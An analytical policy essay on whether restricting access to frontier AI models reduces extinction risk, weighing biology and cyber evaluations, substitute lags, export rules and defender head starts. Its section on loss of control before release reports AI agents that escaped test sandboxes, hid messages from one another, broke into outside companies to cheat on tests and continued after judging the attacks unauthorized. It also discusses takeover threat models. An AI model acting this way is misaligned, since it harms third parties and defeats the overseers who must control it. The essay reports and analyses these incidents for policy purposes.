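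Bostrom also modeled a series of safety tests and found that they don't always lengthen the delay. In one scenario the average wait doubled from 1.5 to 3 years, and the risk at launch fell from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another the average wait fell from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results allowed earlier launches, although the average risk rose slightly. The tests helped in both scenarios because the launch date depended on the results. If officials fix the release date regardless of the results, the tests can still help the developer repair the model, but a model that remains dangerous will be released anyway.

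## Which dangers a restriction on access can reach

A restriction on customers can only prevent disasters that need a customer. Coverage is the share of total extinction risk that passes through the kind of access a restriction blocks. Let R be the total chance of extinction from AI, C the coverage, and b the share of the danger on the blocked routes that the restriction really stops. Then

reduction in risk = R × C × b.

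Since b can't exceed 1, even perfect enforcement removes no more than R × C. In the growth model with γ = 2, a year without AI is worthwhile if it removes about 0.18 percentage points of risk, or 0.64 points if AI would also halve mortality. If the total risk is 1 percent, a year-long ban on all outside use would therefore need coverage of at least 18 percent in the first case and 64 percent in the second, and the risk would have to stay lower after the ban ended. A one-month hold on a model that supplies a tenth of AI's benefits needs to remove only 0.0015 points. Low coverage is therefore a much stronger objection to a general ban than to a short hold, although a short hold also has less danger to remove.

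Coverage is the share of the total risk that a perfect restriction would remove, and estimates of it depend on where people think the danger lies. A user might build a biological weapon with a model's help, or mount cyberattacks that escalate. A model might act beyond anyone's control, either after release or inside the company that built it. Sales might also pay for a race in which companies build dangerous systems too fast. Someone who mostly fears users might put coverage at 60 percent, while someone who mostly fears what happens inside laboratories might put it at 10 percent. If both put the total risk at 1 percent, a perfect restriction removes 0.6 percentage points by the first person's estimate and 0.1 by the second's. With γ = 2 and growth as the only benefit, only the person who fears users can support the year-long ban.

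### How hard it is to kill everyone

Most of the disasters people fear from AI would leave survivors. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes omnicidal scenarios to build support for preventing them, but even these include events that kill "almost all" humans, which would not count as extinction.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether an AI could cause human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, too few to irradiate all its farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent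 of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. The team thought someone could design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, but the attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Very powerful greenhouse gases, produced secretly in enormous quantities, could make the planet uninhabitable.

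To carry out any of these plans, an AI would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will build such a system, perhaps by accident, but argues against giving up AI's benefits to avoid such an uncertain danger.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI that had taken control would have no reason to hurry and could hunt down survivors over centuries by ordinary means. A terrorist, by contrast, has to finish before survivors organize, and may depend on the same society that the attack destroys. The reply doesn't show that an AI is likely to take control. But if its argument is right, the risk of extinction comes mostly from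 loss of control, and misuse by customers accounts for a much larger share of the risk of catastrophe than of the risk of extinction.

### A user with a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory on a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which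 group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), and they did so about six days sooner. They also reached most intermediate steps more often. But the models frequently gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

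Nine successes are too few to show that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

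That estimate also implies a limit on what a restriction could do about people like these. If AI multiplies their successes by 1.42, taking it away prevents about 30 percent of them (1 - 1/1.42), because the rest would have succeeded anyway. At the top of the estimate's range it prevents about 62 percent, and at the bottom it prevents none. The effect may be larger now, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025 and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the trial was also easier than a real attack, because it supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one working project.

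Skilled teams probably gain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report that came with its Mythos 5 model in June, describes an exercise in which six teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The test was small, and Anthropic ran it on its own model. Every team had the model, so there was no comparison group, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

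Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most of the world's leading experts, but could probably speed up a well-resourced team developing a new biological weapon and materially raise the team's chance of success. The company said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the resulting risk of catastrophe was low but higher than before.

A restriction on customers works best against the people least able to cause extinction. A beginner depends on an account that the developer can close, and has trouble making even one virus in a well-equipped laboratory. A state weapons program is much closer to being able to produce the combination of pathogens that Vermeer's team imagined, and doesn't need an account. Anthropic admits that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's full biological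 abilities, for example by stealing the weights. The developer's security protects against this regardless of who the customers are.

A developer can also block dangerous biology without withholding the whole model. Anthropic sells the same model to the public as Fable 5, with filters that pass certain requests to an older model, and is giving vetted researchers access to the full biological abilities. If the filters work, they prevent much the same danger from ordinary users as withholding the model would, while depriving everyone else of far less.

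### Cyberattacks that escalate

Frontier models have most clearly become more dangerous in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI thinks this would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an earlier Anthropic model became the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

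A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. It completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models were ahead of that trend.

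The simulated networks were easier targets than most large organizations. The attacker started with a foothold inside, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore says it can't tell from these tests whether the models could break into well-defended systems.

Even a much more capable attacker would be far from able to kill everyone. A cyberattack could cut off power to hospitals or wrongly convince a government that an enemy was about to strike. The worst result of that mistake would be nuclear war, which Vermeer's team thought would probably leave survivors. Preventing cyberattacks by customers may therefore be a good reason to restrict a model, as the American order of June 2026 does, while doing very little to reduce extinction risk. Cyber skill adds more to that risk when thieves use it to steal a model's weights or when a model uses it to get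 out of a test environment, and limiting the number of customers does not make the model less skilled.

Outsiders can also get past a restriction. Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had reached its restricted model through a contractor's systems, days after the limited release (Jungco, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, 2026). Some skeptics doubted that the model was special enough to restrict, noting that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Unauthorized access and an equally good rival both lower b in the formula. Withholding the model also hurts defenders, who use the same skill to find and repair flaws in their own software.

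### A released model that nobody controls

A model can also cause harm that no user intended. Anthropic's system card lists two dangers that arise only once a model is generally available. A model with bad goals might undermine research at other large AI developers or decisions inside major governments. For either to happen, many important organizations would have to use the model and trust its output without being able to check all of it. Anthropic judges the overall risk from such behavior to be very low.

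Keeping the model away from those organizations closes this route while the restriction lasts. In Growiec and Prettner's chain of probabilities, disaster requires that AI first take over the important decisions. If thousands of companies and agencies gradually handed over one task after another, a limit on outside use would slow that takeover. The government wouldn't need to know in advance whether the model's goals were bad. This is probably the strongest argument for access control as a defense against extinction, because it applies to loss of control as well as misuse.

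Restricting customers' access to a model does not prevent an AI takeover that begins inside the company that developed it. The company's own staff can give the model access to valuable systems and let it work for long periods, often without the filters that protect the public. This less guarded internal use can continue even when customers are barred from the version with the most safeguards.

### Loss of control before release

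Safety tests before sale are standard for many products whose main risk is to the buyer, such as cars and toys. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this approach is inadequate for AI. METR wrote this eighteen months before the events of July 2026.

That month, during internal cybersecurity tests, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. It ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to leave each other messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide the work.

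The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93 percent came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Many kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answers because they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. Some continued even after noting in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized.

The first unauthorized message dates from May 12. An internal team noticed some of the behavior in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand how extensive the behavior was. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. The United States had restricted the release of GPT-5.6 only weeks before the attack, but that restriction could not have prevented it because the model mainly responsible had no customers.

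Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the real systems of three organizations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. The tests ran in an outside contractor's environment that was connected to the internet by mistake, although the instructions told the models it was not. Anthropic therefore considers this closer to an operational failure than to a model with bad goals. But one model continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real. A second, Mythos 5, noticed that it might be on the real internet but then reasoned that everything was simulated after all, and only the third and newest model stopped.

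Anthropic had switched off its usual filters to measure what the models could do, and it says the filters on its public models would have blocked the attacks. If so, the incidents are weak evidence that released models endanger customers and much stronger evidence of danger inside the laboratory.

Government testing can create the same problem. In late July, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. Investigators found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and even targeted real software developers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The filters were off here as well. AISI argues that its tests exist to bring out such behavior before more capable models spread widely. That is a good reason to run them, but a government that requires more tests before release also needs to seal the test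 environments.

None of these incidents came close to causing extinction. Of Vermeer's four requirements, OpenAI's agents met at most part of one, since they went undetected for a while. They were not trying to hurt anyone, they controlled computers, not weapons or factories, and they depended entirely on people to keep those computers running. Still, they got around several technical barriers and worked together toward something nobody had asked for. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get.

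Internal use becomes more dangerous if a model does AI research. A model with bad goals could then influence how the company trains its successor, and the fault could persist through several generations before any of them reached a customer. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, expected in 2025 that the most capable systems would exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. Skilled researchers are an AI company's scarcest resource, so it has a strong incentive to use its best model to replace or speed up their work. Each improvement then helps to make the next one, while competitors and overseers see none of it. If disaster came this way, restricting customers' access would do almost nothing to prevent it.

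### Would lower sales slow the race?

Supporters of restrictions can reply that customers matter to this route as well, because what they pay helps a company buy the computing power to train its next model. If a government prevents those sales, the next model should arrive later, and so should any danger it brings.

OpenAI's accounts suggest how large this effect might be. Its sales of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 covered a little under half of its costs. Suppose a restriction cut sales by a fifth, investors made up none of the difference, and OpenAI reduced its spending by the same $2 billion. Total spending would fall by about a tenth. If progress slowed in proportion, a model that would have taken twelve months to develop would take a little over thirteen. The delay would probably be shorter, because OpenAI would also spend less on serving customers and could protect its research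 budget.

A long restriction might do more damage to a company with large fixed bills. If Anthropic's sales fell by a fifth, its run rate would drop from $81 billion to about $65 billion, less than the $70.7 billion in commitments due within a year. The company would then need new money from investors or lenders, who might refuse if they expected the government to block the next model too. They might instead provide the money if they concluded that the company was about to have something extraordinarily valuable.

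In the short run, a restriction could speed up research, because the developer can use the computers that would have served customers to train models or run AI researchers. If the government restricts only one company, many of its customers will buy from a rival, and much of their money will still fund AI development. Foreign developers would lose no revenue from the restriction.

Outside access can also speed up the race directly, when other developers use a model to build their own. Anthropic worries about speeding up companies that might produce equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", so it has given Fable 5 filters against requests to help develop frontier models and attempts to copy its abilities. A restriction on access would also prevent such uses, at least of the withheld model, but the filters do so without taking the model away from hospitals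 or banks.

A restriction on access might slow development somewhat by lowering revenue, and would slow it more if it were long and covered every leading company. Whether a delay of weeks or months makes extinction less likely depends on what safety researchers do with the time. The possible delay is a weak reason to restrict a model that would otherwise be safe to sell.

### What withholding hides

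Critics argue that restrictions make the internal danger worse, because few outsiders can examine a model that nobody can buy. After a release, competitors, journalists and academics can check the company's claims. If the government delays release, it widens the gap between what a laboratory has and what everyone else knows about.

The Hugging Face incident supports only part of this argument. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what its agents were doing in May and June, but releasing other models publicly would not have revealed it. Outsiders needed access to the company's records, and they eventually got some. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026),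 OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the weeks when the agents first learned to communicate, or the six days afterward when they broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

Outsiders can scrutinize a model that hasn't been released to the public. AISI tested Anthropic's model while only selected organizations could use it, and published the results. But this scrutiny depends on permission, whereas ordinary customers can publish what they find without asking. A company can choose which dates and records investigators see, and a government that controls access may have its own reasons for secrecy.

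Withholding a model may also change how its developer uses it. A company that can't sell its best system still has to justify the cost of training it, and the obvious alternative is to use it for research. The company would then have sole use of the world's strongest research tool for as long as the restriction lasted. That would increase the danger Apollo Research describes, and the formula for coverage leaves out this effect.

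An example with invented numbers shows how more intensive internal use could offset part of a restriction's benefit. Suppose the total risk is 1 percent, including 0.3 percentage points from customers' use and 0.6 from internal use. A year-long restriction that stops two-thirds of the danger from customers removes 0.2 points, which is just enough to justify a year's delay if γ = 2 and growth is the only benefit. If more intensive internal use raises the danger from that source by a tenth, it adds 0.06 points. The net reduction is then 0.14 points, which is too small to justify the delay.

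Rules for the laboratory could prevent that increase. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access, tightening control of model weights and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning. A government could require measures like these and send inspectors to check them. If the measures cut the internal danger in the example by a third, they would remove 0.2 points, as much as the restriction on customers does, and everyone could keep using the model.

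## How long a restriction holds and what the time can buy

A restriction on customers works only while the people it shuts out can't get anything nearly as good. A substitute might be a rival company's model, an open-weight model, a foreign service or a stolen copy. Once someone can get one, the restriction no longer blocks the danger from that person, and b in the formula for coverage falls.

### Copying gets cheaper

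Once someone has shown that a capability is possible, reproducing it becomes cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms need less computing power, and knowledge spreads. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, examines what this means for a government trying to keep a dangerous capability away from untrustworthy actors. Each actor compares the capability's value with the cost of acquiring it, so more actors find it worth acquiring as the cost falls. The government still tolerates access by only a few, so the gap between demand and permitted access widens. Enforcement therefore gets harder every year and can eventually cost more than the government can sustain, even if the policy never changes.

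The arithmetic below follows the same logic with invented numbers and is not RAND's own model. Let C be today's cost of copying a capability, h the number of months in which that cost halves, and V the capability's value to an actor. The actor acquires it after

t = h × log₂(C/V) months.

If copying costs $100 million today and the cost halves every six months, a group that values the capability at $10 million waits about 20 months. Export controls that doubled the cost would make that group wait another six months, and controls that raised it tenfold would add about 20 months. A state that values the capability at $2 billion would pay at once in either case. This is why Sytsma finds that such tools matter only to actors close to deciding to copy, and that they buy time but may not contain the capability permanently.

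How long a restriction holds also depends on the cost of enforcement. Suppose a government must watch five actors at $20 million each, the number of actors doubles every year, and the government can afford $400 million. The cost reaches that limit after two years. With a method whose total cost rose by only a fifth each time the number doubled, it would take more than seven years. Checking chips where they are made, instead of visiting every buyer, might be one such method. Sytsma recommends investing in methods like that and using the time to protect the other things an attacker needs besides the model.

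Still, not everyone will necessarily catch up with the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Matching the newest model is therefore getting more expensive, even though matching last year's is getting cheaper. A government may be able to keep its own country ahead for years, but it can keep a particular capability out of the wrong hands for much less time.

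### How many months before a substitute arrives

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, AISI estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In *Cut Off*, an essay on access to frontier AI, Leicht estimates that "fast followers" such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek are six to nine months behind. The estimates cover different models and tasks, but all fall between about four and nine months.

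A three-month hold would therefore usually end before an open-weight substitute appeared. If a substitute appeared after four months, a year-long hold would block the danger for only a third of its length. The economic cost would also fall from then on, because ordinary customers could switch to the substitute. But many companies, unlike criminals, would hesitate to run a downloaded Chinese model on sensitive data.

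Open-weight release is only one route to a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives each route a constant chance per year of succeeding and adds the chances together. Suppose an attacker could steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, copy the model's behavior or wait for a rival's release, and each would take a year on average. With all four routes open, the average wait for the first to succeed is three months. Closing one completely raises it to four months. American open models are a further route, since the White House exempts open models from its framework.

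Restricting access can lengthen the lag, because some developers catch up by distillation, training a model on another model's output. Leicht points out that distillation requires more or less unrestricted access to the original model. The United States has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, which it released on July 16, 2026. The Chinese government denied this and said that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. If the accusation is right, the published lags come from a period when competitors could use the best American models, and a withheld model would stay ahead for longer. Otherwise, withholding a model does little to slow competitors.

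To stop distillation, a government has to know who the customers are. But the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that a restricted Chinese company can legally get access through an unrestricted subsidiary in Singapore.

Restrictions may also give others a reason to catch up. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* explains that critics of strict export controls think the controls encourage competing technologies, which may end up better than the American ones. These critics would rather "flood the zone" with American products so that nobody buys Chinese ones. CSIS thinks both sides are wrong and that there may be no right answer. A hold of a few weeks is unlikely to create a foreign industry, but repeatedly cutting off foreign customers might.

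### The lag in a dangerous capability

A leaderboard that averages many tasks can hide a large difference between models on the task that matters. As Commey notes, a model may substitute well for a restricted one in finding software flaws but poorly in breaking into a network by itself. Two models with the same overall score can be months apart on either task.

The lag can be longer for dangerous skills if developers deliberately remove them. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Removing material on cyberattacks from the training data is harder to undo than adding a safety filter, because the model never learns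 the skill. But Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that no current method can completely eliminate the risk.

The lag may already be zero for other dangers, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Withholding a newer American model would not have stopped them, though it might prevent attacks that need more skill.

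A restriction should therefore last as long as the lag in the capability that worries the government. The four-to-seven-month estimate for cyber tasks is relevant to the American order of June 2026, but it has little bearing on biology, where an attacker may need much longer to acquire materials and laboratory skill than to acquire a model.

### What China's draft export rules would do

Chinese companies supply many of the open-weight models that could replace a restricted American one, so how long a restriction holds depends partly on the Chinese government. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal in early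 December.

The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), or ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), no released Chinese model is thought to have crossed the computing threshold, and the largest have used about a fifth of that amount. Four models exceed 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The top-ten test is very broad because the draft names no ranking body and a high place on a single measure could be enough.

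The rules are stricter for cyber capabilities. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, lists a ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. Exporting AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would require a licence. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry's stated reason is that such tools could reach "non-state actors or malicious entities". If China enforced these rules, the lag in dangerous cyber skills would probably grow more than the lag in general ability.

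The draft has large exceptions. It exempts AI technology that is already public, including weights people have downloaded. Akin reports that only moving a restricted model onto infrastructure abroad would count as an export, so foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces. The ministry also promises to license open-source work automatically on registration. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, warns in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that companies can't yet rely on this easing because it is still only a draft. The duty to register exports, however, took effect immediately, and the firm says it covers licensing weights to a foreign user.

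Registration doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle so far. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with Chinese state media, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, six days after the announcement. If approvals stay that quick, the supply of open models will hardly change. If officials started holding each model for three months, a four-month lag would grow to seven months for everyone outside China.

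Before the rules are final, they could speed up releases. ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to rush out large models while publication still exempts them. Companies could also keep later models just below 2 trillion parameters, but that gets harder as models grow. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

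The draft did not cause all the recent caution among Chinese developers. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organizations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement. Tighter rules would create problems for ordinary users. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, points to Indian businesses that run Chinese models on their own computers and now face uncertainty about future releases.

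### If one country holds back

Many American critics of restrictions argue that restraint would hand China the lead. NIPP (2026), an American defense policy institute, thinks agreed rules would disproportionately disadvantage the United States, because China has a history of taking the benefits of agreements while preventing others from enforcing its obligations. Another of its papers argues that arms control doesn't suit AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over the chips, factories, talent and energy that produce it. NIPP writes that "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage."

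The argument is much stronger against a limit on training than against a limit on customers. If the government keeps a model from customers, the company can still use it and train the next one. The company loses revenue, but by the earlier estimate for OpenAI, a three-month hold would delay its next model by a few weeks at most. The country would lose more if its own businesses and armed forces couldn't use the model, but the government can avoid that by giving them access first.

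China may also be less single-minded about getting ahead than the argument assumes. When Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying them, although they were better than the Chinese alternatives. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, takes this as the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out sprint. By the end of 2025, more than 700 Chinese AI models had also completed a government filing before going on the market, and the industry still moved fast. But Beijing's wish to create demand for Chinese chips could also explain the H200 decision, since a country can accept slower progress now to depend less on its rival later.

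Others reply that a country with a large lead can wait without falling behind. If the United States is nine months ahead, it can spend three months on safety and still be six months ahead, but the same pause would use up a three-month lead. A restriction also works less well when the lead is small, because a close rival will soon offer a substitute.

The United States has tried to preserve its lead by limiting exports of advanced chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that these controls will largely fail to slow China if the United States relies on them alone, only partly because of smuggling. ChinaTalk says China still has less computing power than the United States, yet estimates put its developers four to nine months behind.

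A third reply is that rivals can agree to hold back together. RAND has studied the race to artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether the race has this form depends on how great the danger is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing gains a country 10 units and adds a 5 percent chance of a disaster in which it would lose 100. The expected loss is 5, so it races. If it would lose 300, the expected loss is 15, and the country is better off holding back even if its rival doesn't. Leaders who believed the danger was that great wouldn't need a treaty to hold back, although they would still want one to restrain the other side.

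Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make itself resilient enough to avoid a strategic disaster whichever way AI develops, rather than choose between racing and restraint. This resilience would still be useful after any restriction expires, and it doesn't depend on what China does.

### What defenders can do with a head start

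The most direct use of a hold is to let defenders have the model before attackers do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing works this way, and so does tiered access in general. Early access protects nobody, however, until the defenders have found the flaws, written the repairs and installed them. Commey calculates the chance that they finish before attackers get a substitute and before the public release:

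P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 - e^(-(μ + λ)τ)).

Here τ is the length of the window in years. Defenders take 1/μ years on average to finish, and attackers take 1/λ years on average to find a substitute. The formula gives these chances of success for some illustrative speeds:

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | 3-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months | 78% | 80% |
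| 4 months | 4 months | 39% | 50% |
| 12 months | 4 months | 16% | 25% |
| 1 month | 12 months | 89% | 92% |
| 4 months | 12 months | 47% | 74% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 20% | 43% |

In a three-month window, the defenders' speed matters far more than the attackers'. A cloud company that can repair its systems in a month gets most of the possible benefit from a short window, and a longer one adds almost nothing. A hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment gets little from three months. Extra time also doesn't help much when attackers are fast. In one of Commey's cases, the defenders need two years on average and the attackers need three months, and the defenders' chance of success is 11 percent whether the window lasts one year or forever.

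The formula leaves out faulty repairs and leaks from the chosen defenders. It also assumes the defenders are a single organization, but real defenders finish at different times, and an attacker can look for the slowest.

Most defenders won't be given access to a restricted model. In Commey's illustrative baseline, skilled attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after 1.43, because they have less money and won't steal one. Under those assumptions, the restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders. Releasing the model would add 0.39 units to what attackers have a year later and 0.50 to what defenders have, where one unit is the gain to someone with no way to get a substitute. The case for withholding the model then rests largely on stopping unskilled, opportunistic attackers, who are the least able to cause human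 extinction.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6 percent of them, a head start for defenders followed by open release in 31.3 percent, continued control in 18.3 percent, and open weights with few safeguards in 6.8 percent. These percentages aren't the probabilities that each policy is right. Narrowing the ranges of the assumptions reduced control's share to 7.7 percent, and widening them raised it to 32.3 percent. How the results vary with the harm from opportunistic misuse is more informative than the totals. Control was best in 2.5 percent of cases where such misuse did the least harm and in 38.2 percent of cases where it did the most.

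Developers can use the same months to improve the model's safeguards. This helps most when the model stays on the company's servers, since a skilled user can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights. Even in downloaded models, safeguards may deter casual misuse.

Sytsma argues that in the long run governments will do better to control the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, because those may stay scarce after the models become widely available. In biology this could mean checking orders for the materials that a pathogen requires, and Leicht suggests screening the manufacture of protein structures. Such screening could reduce the danger from every later model, including foreign ones. Nobody could build the system in three months, so a short hold helps only if the work is already well advanced.

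The US government could also use the time during a restriction to negotiate. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked it to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank that assessed their letter, recommends using the government's AI talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. A restriction of a few months is too short to complete an agreement, though it might show the other side that the US will accept some losses.

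An agreement would also hold for only a limited time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous capability, so a limit on computing power has to keep falling to stay effective. Better hardware then lets a violator fit the forbidden amount into a smaller building or spread it across ordinary consumer chips. As the limit falls, enforcement is most likely to fail first at finding hidden computers.

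### Risk postponed and risk removed

Suppose a new model can exploit a certain set of software flaws, and defenders will finish repairing them in twelve months, regardless of when the model is released. Holding the model back for three months cuts the period of danger from twelve months to nine. If the danger is the same every month, the hold permanently removes a quarter of the risk. Now suppose defenders need the model to find the flaws, so they can't start until it is released. The repairs still take twelve months, so the hold delays the period of danger by three months without shortening it.

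Postponing a risk of extinction has some value because everyone gets to live through the extra months, but the value is small. At the growth model's 2 percent discount rate, three months are worth about half a percent of the whole future, so postponing a 0.15-point risk by three months is worth about as much as removing 0.00075 points of risk. The break-even figures for a delay already include this value.

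The same applies to a government that holds back every new model for three months. If defenders use each delay to prepare, they get a head start on every new capability. Otherwise, the same dangers arrive three months later, and each delay still has an economic cost.

### A three-month hold, worked through

A full estimate multiplies the risk that a restriction blocks by the share of it that never comes back. Take a total extinction risk from AI of 1 percent. Suppose 30 percent of it passes through customers, the hold blocks half of that danger while it lasts, and 20 percent of the blocked danger is gone permanently when it ends. All four inputs are illustrative. The hold then removes

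1% × 30% × 50% × 20% = 0.03 percentage points.

If the world went without all of AI's benefits for three months, the hold would have to remove about a quarter of the one-year break-even figure. A hold that costs only a third as much, because people keep using other models, would have to remove a third of that. The required reductions, in percentage points, are:

| γ | Full cost, AI speeds up growth only | Full cost, AI also halves mortality | A third of the cost, growth only | A third of the cost, mortality also halved |
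|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.073 | 0.18 | 0.024 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.16 | 0.015 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.14 | 0.008 | 0.048 |

At full cost, 0.03 points is enough only for a very cautious planner (γ = 3) who expects no medical benefit. At a third of the cost, it is enough for every planner in the table who expects growth alone, but not for any who expects AI to halve mortality. With γ = 1, the hold is not worthwhile at either cost. Someone who measures the cost by what customers pay AI companies today needs under 0.001 points for a three-month hold, far less than any of these figures, and would find the hold clearly worthwhile.

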